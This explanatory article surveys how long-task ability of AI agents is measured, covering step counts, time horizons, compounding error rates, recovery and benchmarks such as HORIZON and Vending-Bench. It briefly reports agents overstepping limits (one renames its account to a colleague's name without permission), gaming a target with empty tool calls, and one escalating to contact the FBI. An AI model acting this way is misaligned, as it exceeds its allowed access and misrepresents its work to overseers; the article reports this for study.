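# Long task chains as a measure of AI agents: steps, time horizons and reliability

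## What counts as a step, a chain and a long task

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model produces an action, such as running a command or clicking a link, and receives the result as new input. This repeats until the model produces a message saying the job is done. Programmers use agents to write and fix software. Other agents shop on websites, query databases or operate a desktop with mouse and keyboard.

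Researchers have tried several ways of measuring how long a task an agent can finish without help. Some count the agent's actions. The best-known measure, the time horizon, uses human working time instead. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organisation METR, introduced it as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which an agent succeeds half the time. "Step", "chain" and "reliably" each have several meanings in current use, so a claim like "this agent reliably completes chains of more than fifty steps" is not yet a measurement of this sort.

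### One repair from start to finish

Suppose a website lets people log in when they leave the password blank, and someone asks an agent to fix it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that develops the Claude models, uses a fault of this kind as an illustration. A run might go like this:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the code for "password" | Three files contain the word |
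| 2 | Read the login file | The text of the function that checks passwords |
| 3 | Run a short script that logs in with a blank password | The login succeeds, so the fault is real |
| 4 | Edit the function to reject blank passwords | The changed lines |
| 5 | Run the tests | One test fails: a missing password now crashes the page |
| 6 | Edit the function to handle a missing password too | The changed lines |
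| 7 | Run the tests again | All tests pass |

The agent then writes a closing message to the user and stops.

The same exchange takes place in every row. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software sends the model the user's request, a list of the tools it may use and a record of everything so far. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call ("run the tests"). It can't run anything itself, so the software runs the command, adds the output to the record and sends the longer record back. The loop ends when the model's response contains no tool call.

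That surrounding software is the scaffold, which many authors call a harness. The model and scaffold together make up the agent, and a test result always reflects both. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes an error caused by the scaffold. A model tries to replace one occurrence of a piece of code, but the scaffold silently replaces every match, and from then on the model is wrong about what the file contains. A better scaffold can also improve results. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the same model finishes measurably longer tasks inside one.

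A step is one action and the result that comes back, shown as one row of the table. A chain is a sequence of steps in which later ones depend on earlier ones. Step 6 makes sense only given step 5, and step 4 would have gone wrong if the agent had misread the file in step 2. The later steps depend less on step 1, since an agent that guessed the right file could have skipped it. This dependence makes long chains fragile, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it unless the agent notices and repairs it, as it did here after the failed test.

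### Four kinds of length

The repair takes seven steps. It might also take a programmer who has never seen the code twenty minutes, take the agent a minute or two, and require the model to read a few thousand words. People easily switch from one of these measures of length to another, which causes much of the confusion about long tasks.

The number of steps in a task depends heavily on the agent. *Reference Tables*, from the software consultancy nilenso, covers four models from 2025 that attempted the same 730 software repairs in the same scaffold. The median run took 29 steps with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 78 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of the difference comes from working habits. Sonnet 4.5 made about three checks for every edit, according to nilenso's *Trajectory shapes* (2026), whereas OpenAI's GPT-5 made about one check for every three edits. For the same login repair,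 an agent with GPT-5's habits might take four steps and a more cautious one fifteen.

An agent can also take many steps because it is failing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) recounts a run in a simulated software company, where the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its last 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. Measured by actions, this is a long chain, with 98 over 22 minutes, but only two of them changed anything outside the agent: renaming the account and sending the misdirected message.

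For this reason, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, however many attempts a particular agent makes, and an agent that spends fifty actions failing at something simple has not done a long task. This definition is better for describing tasks, but it requires somebody to know the shortest route. An expert can demonstrate that route for a purchase on a website, but nobody knows it in advance for a fault in an unfamiliar program.

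A step count can also be the number of steps that the evaluators allow. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of 200 tasks perfectly when allowed 100 steps and 76.5% when allowed 200 steps. So "a hundred steps" may mean the steps a task needs, the steps an agent took or the steps it was allowed, and a reader who sees only the number can't tell which.

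Human working time avoids some of this because it doesn't depend on how the agent does the job. Vals AI, a company that publishes benchmark results, sorts the 500 repairs in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified by how long a person would need: 194 take under 15 minutes, 261 take between 15 minutes and an hour, 42 take one to four hours and three take longer. But a repair that takes a person longer isn't always harder for an agent. Claude Opus 5 solved 98% of the shortest group and 90% of the one-to-four-hour group, while DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of the shortest and all 42 of the one-to-four-hour repairs. An hour of human work also doesn't translate into a set number of steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents usually take fewer actions than people do, since they can often write a piece of code in one go and have less to look up.

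The agent's own running time is another separate measure, and the one readers most often confuse with the time horizon. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for both in the winter of 2025–26. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's stopping lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 at that time was nearly five hours, but that is how long a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing in a test without interruptions. Anthropic's figures measure how long the agent runs in real use, where users interrupt it and it pauses to ask questions.

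The fourth length is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The scaffold sends the whole record back at every step, so a long run can fill the window. Codex then replaces the record with a shorter one that stands in for what has happened, which Bolin calls compaction. An agent can therefore carry out a long chain with a short context window, but it may lose a detail that matters later. Chen and colleagues distinguish three things that can each occur without the others: a long task, which is a property of the task; a long context, which is a property of the model; and long-term memory (information that survives from one session to the next), which is a property of the whole system.

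The time, tokens and fees each step takes depend on the model, the scaffold and the tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports that runs on one set of command-line tasks averaged 239 rounds of the loop, 88.9 minutes, 9.8 million tokens and $10.80 in fees. That comes to about 22 seconds and 41,000 tokens a round, though much of the token total is probably the same record sent repeatedly. The Alex Turner run averaged about 13 seconds an action, most of it spent waiting.

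### From a keystroke to a whole subtask

So far a step has meant one tool call, but that is a convention, and other studies define it differently. For an agent that operates a desktop through screenshots by clicking, scrolling and typing, a step may be a single click. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of exploration tasks, counts only interactions with the environment under study, and excludes taking notes, checking the current state and running calculations in Python. The scaffold in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) works in rounds, each of which may contain many tool calls. In each round, one component specifies a subtask, another carries it out with a fresh context, and the scaffold then audits the result.

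Sources use the same terms for different units. A "turn" in Codex runs from the user's message to the agent's reply and, as Bolin points out, may include hundreds of tool calls, while each of the 81 "turns" of waiting for Alex Turner was a single action. An "episode" is one pass through the loop in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, but one complete attempt at a task in the survey by Chen and colleagues.

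The login repair is one turn in Codex's sense, perhaps two subtasks (finding the fault and fixing it) and seven tool calls. If the agent had to type its edits into a text editor one key at a time, the repair would take several hundred keystrokes. Depending on the unit, the same work counts as far fewer or far more than fifty steps, even though the agent is equally capable in each case.

### Why a thousand short problems are not a long task

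Even with the unit settled, adding up steps or hours can mislead. An agent that solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row has done a one-hour task a thousand times, and METR does not call this a thousand-hour task. A thousand people could each take one problem and finish in an hour, or a thousand copies of the agent could work in parallel. A mistake in one problem does not affect the next, and the agent does not need to remember anything between problems. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

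METR's rule is easier to state than to apply. Wang, Bai and colleagues lengthen their test tasks in two ways. One inserts extra steps that even a perfect agent couldn't skip, which clearly makes a longer chain. The other joins several independent tasks into one assignment and adds up their lengths, plus an allowance for coordination. By METR's rule, most of that second kind of length shouldn't count. Wang, Bai and colleagues could reply that tasks in a shared setting are seldom quite independent. For example, a robot arm stacking cubes may knock over a cylinder it has just placed, so it has to check. That seems right for robot arms, but it would be a weak defence of a fifty-step score that came from ten unrelated five-step errands.

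### What a claim of fifty steps has to state

Fifty steps is a round figure, and there is no agreed threshold for a long task. Wang, Wen and colleagues write that "No single step count defines a long task", and call a task long when its outcome depends on keeping track of earlier results, maintaining dependencies or recovering from trouble. The newsletter Exponential View has proposed a "99% step-length", which includes a success rate. But the name alone doesn't specify what a step is, or whether the 99% applies to each step or to the whole chain, which are very different standards over fifty steps.

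Instructions can also inflate a step count. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude models worked better when the prompt gave them a target such as "make 50+ tool calls", because they then checked things instead of speculating. Under the same prompt, Gemini and Grok models often made empty tool calls until they reached the target, so many of their counted steps did nothing.

A usable claim therefore has to specify what counts as one step, how far the steps depend on one another, and the domain. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe robot-control agents that manage a single movement reliably but fail completely at three in sequence, a number of steps that web agents handle without trouble. Horizons measured in human time vary just as widely across domains. A METR note (2026) by one of the time horizon's main authors puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software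 and research tasks.

"Reliably" also has to be defined by a success rate. METR's headline figure uses 50%, but according to the same note, some tasks are worth handing over only at 98% or more. A claim that meets all these requirements might read: "On web purchases that need at least fifty clicks or text entries, where each page depends on the one before, the agent completes 90 out of 100 with nobody stepping in."

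Whether a person intervened matters as much as the number of steps. An agent that stops every ten steps to ask a question, or whose user corrects it along the way, has completed several short chains joined by a person. In Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, people stepped in 5.4 times per session on average in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Some of those stops are desirable, since an agent that asks before a doubtful action is safer than one that guesses, but any claim about the length of a chain still has to include them.

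Safety evaluators also care about how much human help an agent needs. METR gives priority to measurements that help assess the risks from AI systems acting on their own. A person who approves every action can catch a bad one, but this becomes impractical as the number of actions grows. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks that its customers' agents performed, and in 67% on highly complex ones. An agent that can finish a longer chain alone can take more harmful or mistaken actions before anyone checks. The agent that renamed itself Alex Turner had no permission to edit the staff directory, and nobody stopped it in the 81 turns that followed.

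## How small errors add up over fifty steps

An agent's success rate on whole chains can be far lower than its success rate on single steps. Suppose that every step has the same chance p of going right, that the steps are independent (how one turns out doesn't change the odds of the next), and that one mistake ruins the chain. Two steps then both go right with probability p × p, and all n steps go right with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes about 61% of fifty-step chains (0.99⁵⁰). At 95% per step, it finishes about 8%.

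Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a chain an agent can manage. Setting pⁿ equal to a required success rate s and solving for n gives

n = ln s / ln p

where ln is the natural logarithm. Rounded up, this is the first step at which the success rate drops below s. The table gives both calculations for a range of accuracies.

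| Accuracy per step | Fifty-step chains finished | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 95% | 8% | 14 | 4 |
| 98% | 36% | 34 | 11 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 78% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 | 223 |

To finish 80% of fifty-step chains, an agent needs about 99.55% accuracy per step, or one mistake in 225 steps. To finish 99% of them, it needs about 99.98%, or one mistake in 5,000. A "99%" claim therefore allows about fifty times as many mistakes if it refers to single steps rather than whole chains.

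The lengths in the table grow slowly at first and then very fast. When the error rate e is small, ln p is close to −e, and the length at 50% success is about 0.69 divided by e, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. Raising the per-step success rate from 90% to 95% or from 99% to 99.5% halves the error rate, but the first change adds seven steps and the second adds 69.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can give an illusion of slowing progress. An agent that completes 64 steps half the time needs 98.9% accuracy per step. It needs 99.5% to complete 128 steps half the time and 99.7% to complete 256, so each doubling takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. A test of 500 single steps could easily miss the second doubling, because chance alone typically moves scores at that level by about 0.3 points.

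### What recovery changes

So far one mistake has been fatal, but real agents repair some of theirs, as the agent did in the login repair.

Let e be the chance that a step goes wrong and r the share of mistakes that the agent repairs. Only the unrepaired mistakes spoil the chain, so the chance of finishing n steps becomes

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that makes an error on 2% of steps and never recovers finishes about 36% of fifty-step chains. If it repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls to 0.2% per step and it finishes about 90%.

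Measured recovery rates are lower than nine in ten. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered unaided from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) on desktop tasks and from 66 of 201 (32.8%) on web tasks. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B recovered from only 18.7% of its erroneous steps. If the error rate stayed at 2%, agents with these three recovery rates would complete about 64%, 51% and 44% of fifty-step chains. To complete 80%, an agent would have to recover from 78% of its errors. These recovery rates also depend on what the judges count as an error, since a judge who includes trivial errors will record a higher rate.

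The formula assumes that repairs take no extra steps, but this matters little. In *When to Intervene?* the median recovery took two steps. A fifty-step chain with a 2% error rate per step contains one mistake on average, so repairs would lengthen it to about 52 steps and lower the 90% figure only slightly.

The larger assumptions are that the agent notices its mistakes, that it can undo them, and that each mistake has the same chance of repair whatever came before. Wang and colleagues, who described the Alex Turner run, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The error typically entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Every run in the sample failed, so these figures leave out mistakes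 that agents repaired and are not recovery rates. They do show that agents can have evidence of a mistake in their own record and not act on it.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't always fix a mistake. Wang and colleagues judged that this would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent's notes also doesn't take back a payment or a message it has already sent.

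### An agent's half-life

The same reasoning works with human working time in place of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. In survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail, this chance is called the hazard. A constant hazard makes success decay like a radioactive substance, and the 50% time horizon is the half-life. If T₅₀ stands for that horizon, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

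2^(−t/T₅₀)

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. An hour's work is equally risky whether it is treated as one piece or as six ten-minute pieces, so there is no need to decide what counts as a step. If each step takes a person one minute and the agent gets 99% of steps right, its half-life, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, is 69 minutes.

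The horizon at any other success rate p is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln p / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about nine minutes.

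Ord fitted this half-life curve to METR's results for six agents. He judged, without a formal statistical comparison, that it matched about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable parameters instead of one. He also took the fit as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes, but the shape of the curve doesn't show this. An agent that makes mistakes on 2% of steps and repairs nine in ten of them has the same curve as one that makes mistakes on 0.2% of steps and repairs none.

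In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which raises t/T₅₀ to a power k:

2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

When k is 1, this is the same as the half-life model, and when k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for people was about 0.37.

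This makes a great difference at high reliability. With k at 0.6, the agent with the ten-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks of about half a minute. But the Weibull and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, and Ord notes that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and such a large disagreement between similarly good fits makes a more precise estimate hard to justify.

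### When tasks differ in difficulty

Ord pointed out in a footnote to his 2025 paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling hazard even if agents don't become more reliable as they get further into a task.

Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on easy tasks and 95% on hard ones, and faces equal numbers of each. Over fifty steps it finishes 95% of the easy tasks and 8% of the hard ones, or 51% overall. Raising its average step accuracy of 97.45% to the fiftieth power gives only 27%. If the tasks are twice as long, it still finishes 46%, whereas squaring 51% gives 26%. The risk per step stays the same on any given task, and failures seem to become less frequent only because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks by step fifty.

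Variation within a chain works differently. If the same agent faces a chain with 25 easy steps and 25 hard ones, it succeeds 27% of the time, which matches the estimate from its average accuracy. The estimate is less accurate when one step is much harder than the rest. With 49 steps that never fail and one that fails half the time, the average accuracy is 99% and pⁿ gives 61%, but the agent finishes 50% of chains, and only improving the hard step would raise that rate.

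Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any Weibull curve with k at or below 1 could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from a mixture of tasks on which the hazard rises. A plot of success against task length therefore can't show whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work through a task, however much data it includes.

Repeated attempts at the same task help because they show how much tasks differ. Zhao used the repeated runs in METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. For several of the strongest models, some of these analyses suggested a rising hazard. That interpretation assumes the start of a long task is no harder than the same steps would be in a short task, but Zhao's own experiment, described below, shows that this assumption can fail.

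### When one error leads to the next

In their survey, Chen and colleagues call independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". A null model is a simple assumption that researchers can compare with actual results. The survey describes runs that go either well or catastrophically wrong, rather than a smooth decay, and researchers can't yet reliably predict what makes a run go wrong. Chen and colleagues rely on three studies, some of which support this picture better than others.

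In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models from early 2025 ran a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, started each run with $500. Its final net worth averaged $2,218 over five runs, but was only $476 in the worst. In its shortest run, it treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, and so couldn't stock the machine. It declared the business closed and then, when the $2 daily fee kept leaving its account, tried to contact the FBI. Such breakdowns had no clear connection with the context window filling up.

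A split between good and ruined runs doesn't by itself count against independence, because pⁿ also treats every chain as either intact or lost. The evidence against independence is that, after the first mistake, a single false belief led to one wrong action after another. Suppose errors make up 2% of steps but come in bursts of five. A burst then begins about once in 250 steps, and about 82% of fifty-step chains contain no error, compared with the 36% that pⁿ predicts for scattered errors. In the remaining chains, the agent would have far more to repair than the recovery formula allows for.

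In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) looked for runs in which an agent states a conflict and carries on without resolving it. In one, the agent wrote that its result contradicted a rule in the task, then reversed the parts that broke the rule without asking why they were wrong. Of 16 runs with this pattern, 15 failed, compared with 13 of the 28 without it. Chen and colleagues infer that the chance of an error depends on what happened in earlier steps. However, 44 runs are limited evidence for that claim, and in the failed runs the first unresolved conflict typically appeared 84% of the way through. Hard tasks would also produce both more conflicts and more failures, even if no step affected another. With a second model the gap in failure rates shrank to 20 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

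The third study, *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), analysed far more runs, with 16,758 attempts at software repairs. On SWE-bench Verified, in two of the three scaffolds, the more capable models edited the right functions but still produced a wrong fix in 60–69% of their failures. Chen and colleagues cite this clustering of failures as evidence against the simple formula, but failures would also cluster if the steps were independent and differed in difficulty. The most common type of failure was also different on a second benchmark, where GPT-5 failed most often because it did not find the relevant functions.

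A smaller finding in the same study is harder to reconcile with pⁿ, because the formula treats a finished step as safe, while an agent that keeps working can undo what it has already done. Kim and colleagues examined 914 failures in which the agent had edited the right place. In 97 of them, the agent had written something close to the correct fix and later overwritten or corrupted it. In five, it had written the reference fix exactly, and all five fixes passed the tests when the researchers resubmitted them.

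### Two direct tests

None of those three studies compared pⁿ with the measured success rate of a long chain. Two later experiments did, and the formula underestimated success in one and overestimated it in the other.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs that involve sending requests to online services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. The models passed 93% of single subtasks. Multiplying the subtask rates together predicts a completion rate of about 41% for chains of twenty. The models completed 74% of the chains that at least one model passed, and 61% of all chains.

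Recovery may explain part of the gap, but the design of the test explains some of it too. Few of the twenty subtasks depended on one another, and the grader checked earlier results only where later ones relied on them. An agent could therefore succeed without doing every subtask, and successful runs needed a median of only 14 requests. In 77% of the failed runs, the agent put the system into the right final state and went wrong only in reporting the answer. An agent reports once at the end of a chain but twenty times if it does the subtasks separately, so multiplying the subtasks' success rates counts the risk of a reporting error twenty times.

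In Zhao's experiment, every step had to be right. Qwen3-8B received a starting number and a list of multiplications and additions, with each result feeding the next step. Zhao made 100 of these chains, each with a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and ran the model eight times on each version. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to 48.

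The second half went much worse than the first. If it had been no riskier, the share of runs that completed all 48 steps would have been at least the square of the share still correct halfway, but it was about 50 percentage points below that. Sinha and colleagues also found that step accuracy fell as a task went on. Zhao adds that the length of the whole task can change the accuracy of its early steps, so raising a per-step accuracy p measured on short chains to the fiftieth power may give the wrong success rate for a fifty-step task.

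In Zhao's test of Qwen3-8B, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the loss of accuracy in the early steps, although they added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop in accuracy when its chains grew from 48 steps to 96. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a fresh task, starting from the correct halfway value, its error rate fell back to that of a short chain. Doing this outside an experiment would require already knowing the correct halfway value. Both models are small and neither was acting as an agent, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger systems using tools.

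## Tests that count steps

Zhao's arithmetic chains belong to a group of tests in which researchers lengthen a task step by step and record where models fail. Sinha and colleagues also used arithmetic, but to find out whether models fail at long tasks because they can't plan them or because they make mistakes carrying out the plan. They gave the models the plan, so only execution could go wrong.

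### Adding up numbers from a list

Each model received a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, it got one word, looked up the number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. If "plant" stands for 41 and "chair" for −17, a model given "plant" and then "chair" should report 41 and then 24.

The first experiment used seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Five of the seven got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, so the model's accuracy must have dropped after its near-perfect first turn.

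Larger models lasted for more turns than smaller ones, even though most of the smaller ones could also do a single turn. The gain showed no sign of levelling off, but Sinha and colleagues tested at most four sizes from each family and did not try to fit a scaling law. They also tested the parts of the task separately. Models almost never failed at looking up a number or adding two numbers, however many times they did it. Accuracy declined slowly when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Keeping track of the total seems to cause most of the errors.

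### Models that copy their own mistakes

Accuracy might fall over a long run because the record gets longer, or because it fills up with mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They marked a turn as correct if the model correctly added the new number to the total in the record, even if that total was wrong.

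The models in the first experiment were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the record was fully correct, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further when the record contained more wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, and a series of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum.

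Increasing model size helped with only one of these problems. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but got worse as the share of errors in it rose. Prompting models to reason before each answer did not remove this effect. It disappeared only in Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which had been trained to write out their reasoning first. They were as accurate at turn 100 with a record full of wrong answers as with a correct one. This may be because their training rewarded right answers instead of likely continuations, or because the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so it could not affect later answers.

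Other remedies helped less. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped models that don't reason before answering, but this works only because a model needs just the latest total to continue this task. Asking models to recheck their earlier work helped the Gemma3 models at first, but it used up their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes in the process.

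It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters for agents. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But nobody altered the record of earlier steps in these runs to test whether past errors caused later ones, and the repeated mistakes could also come from tasks beyond the agent's ability. Self-conditioning can't explain Zhao's finding that longer chains lowered the share of runs reaching step 24 without any error, because a run's first error can't result from earlier ones.

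### How many steps fit in one reply

In a further experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave each model a whole list of words at once and asked for the final total in a single reply. They searched for the longest list on which the model was right at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, no model, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could handle more than about six words. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, could handle more than 100. The last column of the table converts these lengths into error rates, on the simple assumption that every step is equally likely to fail and no mistake gets corrected.

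| Model (2025) | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in about 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in about 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in about 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in about 540 |

The developers have since replaced all four models, so these scores are out of date, but they show how widely models released within a few months of one another can differ on a task that a spreadsheet does instantly. The steps also depend on one another less than they appear to, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the multiplication of small matrices (grids of numbers), where order matters. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but they again managed far longer chains with it.

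### The Towers of Hanoi dispute

Sinha and colleagues designed their experiments partly in response to *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles of adjustable length. The best known is the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

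The models solved small puzzles but failed almost every time beyond a certain number of disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence of a basic limit on how these models reason.

Objections followed within weeks. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen pointed out that long solutions didn't fit within the models' output limits, and that some models wrote that they were cutting the list of moves short. Another Apple puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the models scored zero for not solving it. Lawsen also found that models could write a short program that prints the moves for fifteen disks.

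The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct, but the one about output limits explains only part of the result. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, fifteen disks need about 330,000 tokens, far more than the models' limit of 64,000. Ten disks need only about 10,000, and the models were already failing at that size.

Sinha and colleagues offer a better explanation for those failures, which is that the models know the plan but make mistakes in executing it. The models first follow the correct procedure for many moves. On ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first error around move 100. Because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, a small, steady error rate looks like a sudden collapse when researchers plot success against the number of disks. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve 77% of eight-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and 2% of twelve-disk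 puzzles. Systems that check and vote on single moves have since completed more than a million moves without an error.

Execution errors don't explain all of the Apple results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Towers of Hanoi with five disks but failed at the river puzzle with three pairs. That puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves, so the objections don't apply to it. The Towers of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, and models have probably seen its solution far more often than the river puzzle's.

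### HORIZON: lengthening tasks in four domains

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, by Wang, Bai and colleagues, presents HORIZON, a benchmark that applies the same idea to agents, which have to plan as well as execute. It has more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating-system commands, databases and a simulated robot arm. The researchers lengthen each kind of task in levels, by inserting necessary steps or joining tasks together. They collected over 3,100 runs and compared GPT-5-mini with Claude Sonnet 4 in all four domains. Both models date from 2025, so the levels at which they failed are mostly of historical interest, but the shape of the curves may stay relevant for longer.

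Success stayed fairly stable or declined gently over the lowest levels, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for websites and the robot arm, and later for operating systems and databases. After the drop, the two models scored about equally badly in every domain except the robot arm, so very long tasks were of little use for comparing them.

If the error rate were constant, the curve would instead fall fastest at the beginning. Either each added subtask becomes riskier as the job grows, or the subtasks added at higher levels are longer or harder. HORIZON can't fully separate these explanations, because a level is not a fixed amount of work. One more level adds one or two permission checks to an operating-system task and two or three filtering operations to a database task. On websites, it typically adds another errand, which may take about eight actions. These differences also explain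 why web agents' success rates can drop sharply at a low level even though the agents handle more consecutive actions than robot agents.

A task that joins several errands also fails more often simply because every errand has to succeed. A steep drop in success on websites is therefore weaker evidence that agents struggle with long tasks than a steep drop on databases, where the added operations belong to one job.

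Wang, Bai and colleagues also sorted the failures into seven types, and a single run can show several of them:

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails because the agent lacks permission, and it carries on as if the command had worked |
| Instruction | Told to put a block in a bowl of a different colour, the agent picks a matching one |
| False assumption | The agent assumes that every database table has a column for the creation date |
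| Planning | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished copying the data |
| Accumulated error | An early table includes deleted records, and every later analysis reuses it |
| Memory limit | Earlier notices about who owns which files drop out of the context window |
| Forgetting | A shopper told to buy only new goods later adds a refurbished item, with the instruction still in view |

An accumulated error differs from self-conditioning. The agent that reuses a faulty table may do every later step properly and still get a wrong result. Under the marking scheme for the running totals, those later steps would all count as correct.

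The first two types, together with planning and accumulated error, made up 72.5% of the failures. An AI model assigned the labels, and the researchers compared its labels with people's on 40 failed runs. They measured agreement with kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa was 0.84 between the model and one human annotator, but only 0.61 between two human annotators. The model's labels may reflect one person's way of applying the categories, and the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

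Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that more capable models alone are unlikely to solve these problems, and recommend better planning and memory in the software around the model. Their examples make the case for better memory plausible. But they compared only two models in all four domains, too few to show how failures change as models improve. Sinha and colleagues also found large gains from model size and reasoning on their simpler task.

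### Simulated network exercises

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, uses a test with far longer steps. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for attack exercises, and counts how many stages of a fixed sequence an agent completes without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 stages spread over about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete them all. A stage can take many commands, so reaching step 17 can require far more than 17 tool calls.

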